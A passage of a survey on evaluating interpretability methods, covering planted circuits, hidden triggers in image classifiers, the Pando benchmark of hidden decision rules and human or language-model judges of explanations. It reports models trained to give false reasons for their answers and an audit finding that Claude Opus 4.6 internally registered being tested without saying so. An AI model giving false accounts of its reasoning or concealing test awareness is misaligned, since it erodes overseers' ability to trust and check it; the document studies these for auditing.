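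The collection contains 86 small transformers. To test a method for finding circuits, the evaluator has it rank every connection by importance. The score is the probability that a connection from the planted circuit ranks above one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. On 16 of the networks, a method called ACDC, which intervenes on connections and measures the effect, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons, which relied partly on circuits identified by hand, had found little difference between the two.

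The ranking may partly reflect how the researchers planted the circuits. The gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they trained the networks until they passed every interchange test. Subnetwork probing depends on gradients, so it might do better on ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, because setting components outside a circuit to zero changed the output. But replacing those components with their average values did not, and they point out that many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

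### Known and unknown circuits in one benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combines one planted network with four ordinary language models, the largest being Llama-3.1 8B. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. The planted network has a known circuit for this task, so methods can be scored against that circuit, as in InterpBench.

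The ordinary models have no known circuit, so the evaluator measures how well a proposed circuit C reproduces the behaviour of the full network N:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m measures how much higher the network scores the correct answer than the answer for an altered input, such as one with different names. To compute m(C), the evaluator replaces the activations outside the circuit with those from the altered input. To compute m(∅), the evaluator replaces the activations in the whole network. If m is 4 for the full network, −4 with everything replaced and 3 for the circuit, f is 7/8, or 0.875. The evaluator repeats this for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and averages the distance of f from 1, so a lower result is better.

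The two kinds of score can disagree sharply. The table compares results for the sentence task on the planted network and on GPT-2 Small.

| Method | Planted network: finds the known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2: distance from full behaviour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Swapping each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate of the same effect | 0.73 | 0.03 |
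| Gradient estimate with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Gradient estimate in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Similarity of connected components | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Swapping each connection in turn had the best score on GPT-2 but was worse than random at finding the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together. The table doesn't show whether the problem lies in the method or the score, because the two networks were scored differently. Computing both scores on the planted network would help to settle this.

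The benchmark's second part tests whether a method can locate a variable that the model is thought to use. For addition, Mueller and colleagues propose that models carry the one. In 17 + 25 = 42, the units add up to more than 9, so the carry is 1. In 30 + 47, it is 0. If a method has located the carry, copying the activations it identified from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

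On Llama, a method that learns directions in the activations by training on this score reached 65% in its best layer. Choosing among individual neurons reached 58%, and among the features of a sparse autoencoder, 55%. All these scores are hard to interpret because nobody planted the carry in Llama. The methods may have failed to find it, or Llama may do addition some other way.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries raised the scores in this part substantially, often by using small neural networks to translate activations into variables. These gains warrant the same caution as the trained surrogates in completeness scores, because a flexible network may perform part of the computation itself.

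### Triggers hidden in image classifiers

A planted mechanism can also be a fault. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained an ImageNet classifier to respond to 12 hidden triggers. They altered a small share of the training images, about 1 in 3,000 for most triggers, and gave them a wrong label. The triggers were of three kinds:

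- **Patches.** A smiley face pasted anywhere in a picture makes the classifier answer "bullfrog".
- **Styles.** A picture redrawn with the texture of elephant skin becomes "ice cream".
- **Natural objects.** A picture that happens to contain a fork becomes "cicada".

The researchers confirmed that the triggers worked on new images. Patches succeeded 92–98% of the time and styles 82–100%, but natural objects only 31–43%.

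They then ran 16 attribution methods on images with patches and measured how well each map matched the patch's location. Most methods barely beat an edge detector, if at all. The test was easier than finding an unknown fault, because someone looking for one would not already have images that contain the trigger. But it may also have been too strict. A classifier could recognise the smiley face by its mouth alone, and a correct map would then mark only the mouth and score poorly against the whole patch.

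Casper and colleagues also tested seven methods that need no images of the trigger, because they generate pictures that push the classifier toward the wrong answer. The test was human-grounded, since it measured how much these pictures helped people identify the trigger. All seven methods left much room for improvement. The one that did best on average adjusts the internal settings of an image generator until its pictures reliably fool the classifier.

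### A hidden decision rule in a language model

Many tools for looking inside language models are meant for cases where the model's own account of its behaviour is missing or false. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, point out that evaluations often don't test such cases. If an investigator could have learned the rule a model follows by asking it, a good result with an internal tool doesn't show that the tool helped.

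They therefore trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, to follow hidden rules. Each copy answers yes or no to one kind of question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Every question lists ten properties, such as a car's brand, colour and price. Each rule is a random decision tree that uses one to four of these properties. One tree might first check whether the car is new and then compare its price with a threshold that differs for new and used cars.

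Some models also learned to give the true reasons for their answers. Others learned to give false reasons, taken from a second tree that uses entirely different properties, and the rest received no training in explanation. There are 20 models for each combination of subject, tree depth and explanation training (3 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 720). Zhong and colleagues kept a model only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of new inputs.

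The investigator, GPT-5.1, is given ten random inputs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, one tool's output for the same inputs. It writes a rule from these, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other inputs. The score is how often GPT-4.1's predictions match the model's answers, so it doesn't depend on the model having learned the tree perfectly.

The black-box baseline uses only the ten answers. The table shows the average accuracy when the investigator also receives other information.

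| Information besides the ten answers | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Similarity to input words | 74.6% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
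| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Only the two tools based on gradients clearly helped. Gradients measure how strongly each word of the input affects the choice between yes and no, and relevance patching is a modified version of the same calculation. Relevance patching improved on the baseline by 4.7 points without trained explanations and by 3.7 points with false ones. Plain gradients added 2.9 and 2.6 points in the same conditions. The other tools, including the logit lens (which reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were predictions of the next word), gained at most half a point in any condition. When the model's own explanation was true, it was more useful than any internal tool.

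The small gains in accuracy understate how well relevance patching identified the right properties. Zhong and colleagues also compared the properties in the investigator's rule with those in the planted tree, using F1, a score that penalises both missing and extra properties. Without trained explanations, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. For trees of depth four, it raised F1 by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6. A full tree of that depth has 16 endpoints, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them, so an investigator who knows the right properties still can't work out the whole rule.

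For comparison, a simple program generates many decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers and takes a majority vote, without looking inside the model. Its accuracy was 77.1% without trained explanations and 78.5% with false ones, close to the results for relevance patching. The program has the advantage of being designed for rules that are trees. Even so, its results suggest that GPT-5.1 did not make full use of the ten answers, and that internal tools would add less to a better black-box investigator. The evidence that relevance patching reads information from inside the model is stronger for the choice of properties, where the program scored 68.0%.

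Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be the ten answers, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. For an investigator who makes the best possible use of the available information,

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

The term on the right is the information the tool provides about the answer beyond everything else the investigator has. If it is zero, the tool can't help an ideal investigator. But a real investigator could still benefit from a tool that merely makes existing information easier to use, so a gain in the experiment doesn't prove that the tool revealed anything new.

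To find out why most tools failed, the researchers analysed the scores the tools gave to five of the properties in 80 car-buying models. For relevance patching, 55.5% of the variation in scores was explained by whether a property was part of the rule, and only 3.4% by which property it was. For the logit lens, the figures were 2.3% and 46.8%. The logit lens's output mostly reflected the properties mentioned in the question, whether or not the model used them. Scores from sparse autoencoder features separated the properties in the rule from the others no better than chance. These results make it less likely that the tools failed only because GPT-5.1 misread their output.

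The design favours gradients, since the input names every relevant property and a gradient can be summed over those words. A rule that depended on something the model had to infer, such as whether a customer is angry, might produce a different ranking. The sparse autoencoders also came from a public collection made for Gemma before these rules existed, so they may have lacked features suited to the rules. Zhong and colleagues list the small model, the simple rules and the investigator's inability to choose its own questions as further limits.

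They also had an AI agent, Claude Code, try to improve the investigator. In about 25 hours it tested 78 variants, but the best was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than relevance patching, and most of that gain was within the margin of error.

### Realistic training or a known mechanism

The researcher Zach Furman has described a dilemma that affects all such benchmarks. If researchers train a network in a realistic way, they don't know whether it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the training or the algorithm may be unrealistic. The uncertainty about whether Llama uses the carry illustrates the first problem, and the very small gradients in InterpBench's networks illustrate the second.

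Pando avoids part of the dilemma by planting a rule without specifying how the model computes it. The researchers trained the models on questions and answers in the usual way and checked that the models' answers followed the rule. They therefore know which properties determine the answers, but they don't claim that the models represent the rule internally as a tree. This is enough to test whether a tool identifies the right properties, but not whether it finds the right circuit.

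Furman raised the dilemma in answer to one of InterpBench's developers. The developer had argued that known mechanisms reduce many sources of doubt to one problem, making the model organism (a network built for study) realistic enough, and that a better-executed version of InterpBench could plausibly lead to progress. Furman considers work with known mechanisms very valuable and doesn't think the dilemma is insoluble. But he concludes that researchers can't trust a rising score on InterpBench the way they trust one on an ordinary benchmark of model abilities, and that they still need other checks against fooling themselves.

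The developer's argument is persuasive as far as realism can be measured. Gupta and colleagues found that the weights of their networks had similar distributions to those of ordinarily trained ones. When they removed the components that ACDC rejected, the effect on accuracy was also closer to that in ordinary networks than the effect in Tracr's networks was. Researchers could likewise change the training until the small gradients match those in ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues also propose planting many circuits in each network, because a real language model performs many tasks at once. But these comparisons cover only the properties that researchers think to measure, and a circuit that a person designed may still differ from anything a large model would learn.

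### Judging tools by practical use

Some large research teams now put less emphasis on recovering complete mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, Anthropic's team says it had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that investigators need to find out why models misbehaved in real incidents. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more.

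Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends "proxy tasks", meaning problems that researchers can test on today's models. This use of the term differs from the two described earlier.

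In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) evaluated a tool partly by how useful it was in a real audit. In this tool, one language model describes an activation in words, and a second model reconstructs the activation from that description. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested but its answers did not mention this.

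Nobody had planted that behaviour, so the researchers had no known answer to compare the descriptions with and used other methods to check them. They also had AI agents investigate a model with deliberately planted misalignment, and agents with the tool outperformed the baselines. But success in an investigation is not direct evidence of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued about user performance.

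## Whether proxy measures agree with people, and whether language models can stand in for them

Researchers can test whether an automatic score reflects usefulness by computing it for a set of explanations and giving the same explanations to people. If the score is a good proxy, people should do better with the explanations that score higher. Three teams made this comparison for attribution maps in 2021, and none found a strong relationship.

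### Attribution maps and human performance

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to decide whether an image classifier had labelled pictures correctly. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the pictures, and the researchers had altered half of those to fool it. Participants saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence. Most also saw an explanation, either an attribution map or the three training images of the predicted class that the network found most similar.

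On ImageNet, people were right 72.4% of the time with the confidence alone, 72.6% with a Grad-CAM map and 76.1% with the similar images. On dog breeds, which are harder for lay people, they were right 61.7% of the time with the confidence alone, and no explanation improved on that. The similar images and one kind of attribution map significantly lowered their accuracy.

The researchers then compared people's accuracy on the pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly with three localisation scores, which measure how well a map matches a box drawn around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases, so the scores were nearly useless for predicting people's accuracy. But the right answer for these pictures was always "yes, the label is correct", so the result doesn't show whether well-placed maps help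 people catch mistakes.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested the deletion score, which is meant to measure faithfulness. Their 1,150 participants had to learn how a classifier behaves. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a map for each image. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. The researchers measured the usefulness of an explanation method as

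$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people trained with explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people trained without them}}$$

and combined the results of the three rounds. They used three classifiers:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier relied on the background instead of the animal. Grad-CAM had the highest utility, 1.34, and two other methods also helped significantly.
- **Leaves from two plant families.** Two methods based on gradients reached 1.13, and one other method also helped significantly.
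- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** The classifier often confused them. None of the six methods helped significantly.

Deletion scores had a weak and possibly negative relationship with utility. For the first two classifiers, some of the least useful methods were among the best on deletion. Six methods per classifier are too few to establish that the relationship is negative, but the results show that a good deletion score doesn't guarantee usefulness.

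Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on foxes because they show which regions the classifier used but not what it detected in them. A method's maps tended to be less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in both classes, as they did for every method on the foxes. If this is the cause, a more faithful map would not have helped.

The third comparison is from *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which ran 19 studies with 50 people each. Its automatic measures included the Energy Pointing Game, which CBM-Bench also uses. Localisation scores for Grad-CAM maps barely correlated with participants' confidence in the classifier's predictions.

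The evidence against localisation scores is fairly consistent, but these scores don't measure faithfulness. There is less evidence about faithfulness scores, and it comes mainly from one study of deletion.

### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

Studies with people can also give misleading results. In one of HIVE's tasks, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps for bird images, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones. A researcher who only asked whether the explanations were convincing would have rated many explanations of incorrect predictions highly.

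HIVE's main task reduces this problem by showing four predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation, and asking which is correct. With Grad-CAM maps of bird pictures, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier had been right. When it had been wrong, they chose correctly only 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the maps were least helpful on the classifier's mistakes, where people needed the most help.

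Kim, Meister and colleagues acknowledge that 50 people per study is a small sample and that the setting is far from real use. They compared the results with chance instead of with a group that had no explanations, because they had hidden the names of the predicted classes and such a group would have had nothing to base an answer on. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises how HIVE presented models that compare parts of an image with training examples. It objects that participants couldn't see how strongly the model had responded to each example, and that they had to give fine-grained ratings, which vary greatly between people.

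Two of the studies included a placebo explanation, with different results. Colin and colleagues gave one group maps of visually striking regions, computed without the classifier. These had a utility of 0.95 for huskies and wolves, 1.02 for leaves and 0.94 for foxes, so they helped little or not at all.

Nguyen and colleagues included a similar placebo map, which marked the most noticeable object. After they weighted their unaltered ImageNet pictures to match the usual mix of easy and hard cases, people judged the classifier's labels correctly 84.8% of the time with its confidence alone and about 87–89% with any of the three kinds of map. The placebo helped too, so much of the benefit can't have come from information about the classifier. The tasks probably explain the difference, because people can check a label by looking closely at the object but need to know something about the classifier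 to predict its answers.

### Predicting an AI's decision and making one's own

Even asking people to predict a model's decisions may not show how they would use explanations in practice. Buçinca and colleagues compared the two situations. In their first experiment, people predicted what a simulated AI would decide about the fat content of a meal. In the second, other people made the decision themselves, with the AI's recommendation and an explanation to help them. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. The explanations were either photographs of similar meals or lists of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

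| | Predicting the AI's decision | Deciding about the meal |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw explanations | 183 | 65 |
| Preferred similar meals to ingredients | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted similar meals more | 58% | 35% |
| Correct when the AI made a mistake, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI made a mistake, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People preferred one kind of explanation in the first experiment and the other kind in the second. Their accuracy differed between the two kinds only when they made their own decisions, and then they were more accurate with the kind they liked less. A researcher who had run only the first experiment would have concluded that the two kinds were equally effective.

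Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's decision forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decisions can accept the recommendation without much thought. In a small follow-up consistent with this, 11 people thought aloud while deciding, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction experiment. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

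The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but they tested only one topic with a simulated AI. The results still matter for studies like Colin and colleagues', which measure what attentive people can learn from explanations, because busy users may learn much less.

### How many concepts people can use

Concept-based explanations can be too long for people to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues show one that explains the prediction "bedroom" with 37 weighted concepts, from +4.2 for "bed" to −0.1 for "flower". They tested the effect of length with 125 people recruited online. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts present in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts, but only 56.8% when it used 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts, and the researchers conclude that explanations are much less useful in practice beyond that number.

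Even short explanations didn't help people much. They predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time when they saw an explanation with 8 concepts, compared with 60.0% when they saw example images instead.

The exact limit is uncertain because it is based on participants' stated preferences, which Buçinca and colleagues found can be a poor guide to performance. The fall in recognition is better evidence that length matters, but it doesn't show that usefulness drops suddenly at 32.

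Faithfulness scores don't register this cost. Yeh and colleagues' completeness score uses the best available mapping from concepts to activations. If we add a concept c to a set S, the mapping can ignore it, so in principle

$$\eta(S \cup \{c\}) \ge \eta(S)$$

SURF, which adds up concept values multiplied by their importances, doesn't penalize length either, because adding a concept with zero importance leaves the measure's error unchanged. A developer could expand an explanation from 8 concepts to 300 without harming either score, even though few people could follow the result. To catch this, the evaluator has to report the number of concepts separately and decide how much extra length a gain in faithfulness is worth.

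### Concepts with more than one meaning

Whether a concept has a single meaning also matters to readers. A concept with several unrelated meanings is called polysemantic. Alshami and colleagues used two scores to measure this in CBM-Bench. One of them, Concept Polysemantic Entropy, is based on a vision-language model's descriptions of the image regions that activate a concept.

The score rated all five models that discover their own concepts as highly polysemantic. Earlier results from the developers of three of these models, including user studies, suggest instead that most of the concepts have one meaning. Alshami and colleagues attribute the conflict to weaknesses in the score. The evaluator hides everything outside the regions, which can distort them, and the result depends on the threshold for what to hide. Words can also miss visual details or give different-looking things the same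 name. Alshami and colleagues therefore proposed CBM-Bench's other score, which is based on clusters among the regions instead of descriptions in words.

Forty-five people rated 60 concepts between them, and their judgements were compared with both scores. The participants agreed with each other reasonably well (0.698 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The rank correlation with human judgement was 0.175 for the entropy score and 0.513 for the new one. The entropy score is therefore weakly related to human judgement in the expected direction, even though the overall conclusion it leads to about the models seems wrong.

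The reported p-values make the comparison between the two scores less certain. The weaker correlation has the smaller p-value (0.002 against 0.023), which shouldn't happen if both come from the same number of observations. By the usual formula, the weaker correlation would need about 300 observations to produce its p-value, and the stronger one about 20. Alshami and colleagues also point out that these p-values don't show that one score is significantly better than the other.

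### Language models that predict the model's answers

Studies with people can be cheap. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method at $50 per scenario, and one of HIVE's studies cost $70. According to Kim, Meister and colleagues, the main obstacles are usually the time and skill needed to design the study and its interface. Large comparisons still need many participants.

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, replaced the participants with language models. They tested concept-based explanations of text classifiers, which sorted film reviews by sentiment, biographies by occupation and tweets by emotion. Each experiment has three phases:

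1. **Initial phase.** The language model reads a description of the task. It may also learn which concepts matter most for each class in general.
2. **Learning phase.** It sees example texts with the classifier's answers and, in some versions, the concepts that mattered for each answer.
3. **Evaluation phase.** It predicts the classifier's answers for new texts, without explanations. Its accuracy is the score.

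Explanations in the last phase would give away the answers. If the explanation for a new review listed the concept "dull, tedious, lifeless" as strong evidence for "negative", the language model could answer "negative" without having learned anything about how the classifier works. An explanation method that only encoded the classifier's answer would then get a perfect score. The researchers also ran versions without explanations, because a language model can guess the sentiment of most film reviews on its own.

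Running 24,560 experiments with GPT-4o-mini in the role of the user cost about $7. With 30 people per experiment, the same experiments would have needed 736,800 participants.

Accuracies from different experiments aren't comparable, since some texts and classifiers are harder than others. The researchers therefore compared methods in pairs within each setting. A method gets two points for beating the other, one for a tie and none for a loss. If method A beats method B in six settings, ties in two and loses in two, it has 14 of 20 possible points, or 70%, and ranks above B. The final ranking depends on how many other methods each method matches or beats. This ranking ignores the size of each win, so the researchers also tested whether the average differences in accuracy were statistically significant.

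Poché and colleagues report that the language models ranked the explanation methods consistently and that most differences between pairs of methods were significant. They repeated a representative part of the work with two versions of Gemini 1.5. The best method overall was non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits activations into parts that add together without cancelling. Singular value decomposition, another way of splitting activations, scored higher on several of the usual automatic metrics, but its concepts were less useful for predicting the classifier's outputs. Common metrics again favoured the less useful explanation, although here the user was a language model.

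Consistent rankings show that the test is reliable, but not that people would rank the methods in the same order, since language models trained on similar text may share the same habits. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' results correlated highly with people's, and they present their method as an approximation that can help decide which human studies are worth running. A language model can probably read a list of 100 concepts without tiring, so it may not show the effect of length that Ramaswamy and colleagues found in people.

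Accuracy in predicting the classifier's outputs can be evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a false explanation should lead to wrong predictions. Withholding explanations in the last phase also rules out the case in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, where highlights helped users only by signalling when the model was right. If accuracy is low, the explanation may be false or just unclear. High accuracy is informative only if the new texts include cases where a false explanation would lead to a different prediction than a true one.

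### Language models that rate explanations

A language model can also rate explanations directly. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, proposed developing metrics from human judgements so that researchers wouldn't need a new human study for every method. They warned that such metrics might pick up misleading patterns in the judgements and fail on new explanations.

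Karadag, Oklan and colleagues released *CBX-Bench*, a benchmark of this kind for CBMs, in August 2026. They first collected human judgements of explanations from three CBMs on 300 images of birds, everyday objects and scenes. Annotators, mostly students, saw an image, its true class, and two models' predictions with up to five top concepts each. They chose the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of the 900 comparisons. All three agreed on only 31% of them, and 12% had no majority.

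The automatic judges are five small open models from the InternVL, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers didn't use the human judgements to choose these models or to train them. They used them to choose the rating scale (1–5, 1–7 or 1–9) and the way to combine the five ratings. Adding up ratings on the 1–9 scale matched people best. The benchmark converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

$$q = \frac{\text{sum of the five ratings} - 5}{40}$$

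Ratings of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 7 add up to 33, which gives a score of 0.70. The table shows how often the ratings on the 1–9 scale matched the annotators' majority.

| | Clear human preferences only | Including ties |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 34.9% |
| Best single model | 63.3% | 57.5% |
| Panel, majority vote | 51.5% | 51.4% |
| Panel, sum of ratings | 70.7% | 56.9% |
| Panel, sum of ratings, where all annotators agreed | 83.3% | 75.6% |

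The panel is clearly better than chance, but its advantage over a single model disappears when the comparison includes ties. Part of the reason may be that sums between 5 and 45 rarely tie, which helps when people have a clear preference but hurts when they have none. The vote ties whenever no answer has a majority, which would explain why it did so badly on clear preferences.

Karadag and colleagues calculated this agreement on the same judgements they had used to choose the scale and the summing rule, so it may be too high. The effect is probably small, because the summed panel also reached 67.3% on each of the other two scales. A larger uncertainty is whether the agreement extends to new kinds of explanation. For example, the benchmark ranks CaBM, a model that derives its concepts from image captions, first on both data sets where it was tested, but the human study didn't include it.

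The researchers also tried asking the language models to compare two explanations side by side, as the annotators did. Swapping the order of the explanations changed the preferred one in 17% to 33% of comparisons, depending on the model. Rating each explanation separately avoids this problem.

Even perfect agreement with the annotators would mainly show that the panel can judge plausibility, because neither the people nor the language models saw how a CBM responded to other images or to changes in its concepts. The language models' instructions list "concept faithfulness" as a criterion but define it as whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance". Karadag and colleagues caution that a top rank doesn't prove that an explanation is fully faithful.

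Asking judges to predict a model's answers from an explanation can show that the explanation is false, even if they would rate it highly. For the imaginary skin-lesion classifier that relies on rulers, judges would probably prefer the explanation that names the lesion's ragged border. But if they used that explanation to predict the classifier's answers, they would wrongly predict its answer for a smooth, harmless lesion photographed beside a ruler.

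## What success or failure on a controlled task can establish

Researchers run controlled tasks on robots, imaginary birds and planted circuits because they want to know how an explanation method will behave on models that nobody built for testing. When a method fails, the inference to other models depends on a short argument:

1. A generally faithful method gives the correct explanation wherever the method applies.
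2. On a controlled task, the evaluator knows the correct explanation.
3. The method applies to this task, and its explanation was wrong.
4. Therefore, the method is not generally faithful.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so defending the method means rejecting one of them. Premise 1 is close to a definition, but stricter than most developers would accept, since faithfulness is a matter of degree. If "generally faithful" means "nearly correct in nearly all cases", a single failure proves little, and the evaluator needs to measure the failure rate over many networks.

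Premise 2 is false when an evaluator mistakes the data rule for the model's rule, as with the red triangles. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) therefore scores explanations against the features that influence the model's prediction. *AttributionLab* (2023) designs the network as well as the data, so the evaluator knows which features the network uses.

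Premise 3 requires the test to match what the developers claimed. TCAV did badly on CEBaB's restaurant reviews, but its developers had never claimed that it could estimate the effect of one edit on one review. *What's your Use Case?* (2023) proposes splitting the broad goal of explaining a model causally into separate claims, each with its own method of evaluation, so that a failed test counts against a particular claim.

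Zhong and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the failures in Pando, their benchmark of hidden decision rules. They call the negative results "informative as a lower bound", because tools that do poorly in such a favourable, simplified setting are unlikely to succeed in harder audits of real models. This assumes that the test is easier for the tool than the real task would be. Pando was easier in most respects, since the rules were short and every relevant property appeared by name in the input. However, the sparse autoencoders came from a collection that predated the rules, and an auditor with a bigger budget could train new ones. The lower-bound argument is therefore more convincing for tools that need no training of their own, such as the logit lens.

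### Why success supports less

A method that gives the right answer on a controlled task may still be wrong elsewhere, so passing makes it more likely, but not certain, that the method is generally faithful. The size of the increase depends on how often unfaithful methods would pass the same test. Suppose that half of all new methods are generally faithful and that 95% of the faithful ones pass. The table shows the probability that a method is faithful after it passes or fails.

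| Share of unfaithful methods that pass | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% |

A failure on the easier test is much more informative than a pass, whereas either result on the harder test is informative. The asymmetry therefore depends partly on test design, and an evaluator can reduce it by including cases that a faulty method would fail.

Applying these figures to real models assumes that passing means the same thing there as on the controlled task. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) calls this the transferability assumption and argues that evaluators who don't examine it cannot see the gap between what a benchmark measures and what the broader ability requires. *Measuring What Matters* requires that a real task share the mechanism behind a finding, which makes the assumption specific enough to check.

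Skirzyński and colleagues describe real systems structured like their benchmarks, in which a language model answers fixed questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next action. Suppose the agent may delete a file only if all ten answers are "yes", and each answer is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others. The system will then wrongly block about 18% of safe deletions, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18. Small errors had large effects on the Sudoku boards for the same reason. If the rule needed only six "yes" answers out of ten, a single error would rarely matter and the Sudoku finding would not apply. A developer can check whether a system shares this mechanism by reading the rule and measuring the error rates.

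The mechanism is harder to check for an explanation method. Relevance patching did well on Pando, where the input named every relevant property, but that result doesn't show how well it would do when a model has to infer the property. Zhong and colleagues accept that success on their benchmark does not guarantee success on harder tasks.

### When the test network is unnatural

When a method fails on a controlled task, its developers can blame the network. Subnetwork probing, which depends on gradients, did badly on InterpBench's planted circuits, but the gradients in those networks were unusually small. *AttributionLab* concedes that an evaluation limited to designed networks might be biased, so it uses them as a sanity check rather than a full evaluation. It also points out that developers usually present attribution methods as suitable for any model, which would include designed networks.

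Failure on a controlled task counts against developers who claim that their method works on any network. Other developers may claim less, for example that their method works on networks trained in the ordinary way. They should then say which property of ordinary networks the method needs, so that someone can train test networks with that property and run the method again. Success would show a condition for using the method, while another failure would mean that the missing property can't excuse the first one.

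The procedure works only for properties that somebody has thought of, so it can't fully resolve Furman's dilemma of choosing between realistic training and a known mechanism. The objection also applies to successes, because a method that finds a planted circuit may fail on an ordinary network.

### When several explanations fit the same behaviour

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every example. A network that computes f = x₁ and one that computes f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 then give identical outputs on all the data. An explanation that assigns all the importance to x₁ is right about the first network and wrong about the second, but these outputs can't show which network is which. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available observations fit several values of it equally well, as they do here for the weight on x₁. An evaluator can tell the networks apart by setting x₁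 = 4 and x₂ = 2, which gives 4 from the first and 3 from the second.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem underlies many failures of explanation methods, and distinguishes two sources of it. Underspecification means the data leave several explanations open, as with x₁ and x₂. Overdetermination means the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. In the paper's example of overdetermination, a network has an input X that is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, that both copy X. The output is 1 if either node is 1.

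An evaluator looks for the part of the network responsible for this behaviour by setting the nodes outside a proposed circuit to 0. The table shows what the network and three proposed circuits output.

| Input and intervention | Network | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, with A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
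| X = 0, with B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits match the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable and any reason for choosing one applies equally to the other. Setting individual nodes to 1 rules out every circuit except the one with both nodes.

Several different explanations of the same network can all get perfect scores. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found many circuits that reproduced the network perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. They also tested two different algorithms for XOR with interchange interventions, the method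 that InterpBench uses to plant circuits. Each algorithm got a perfect score in several different places in the network.

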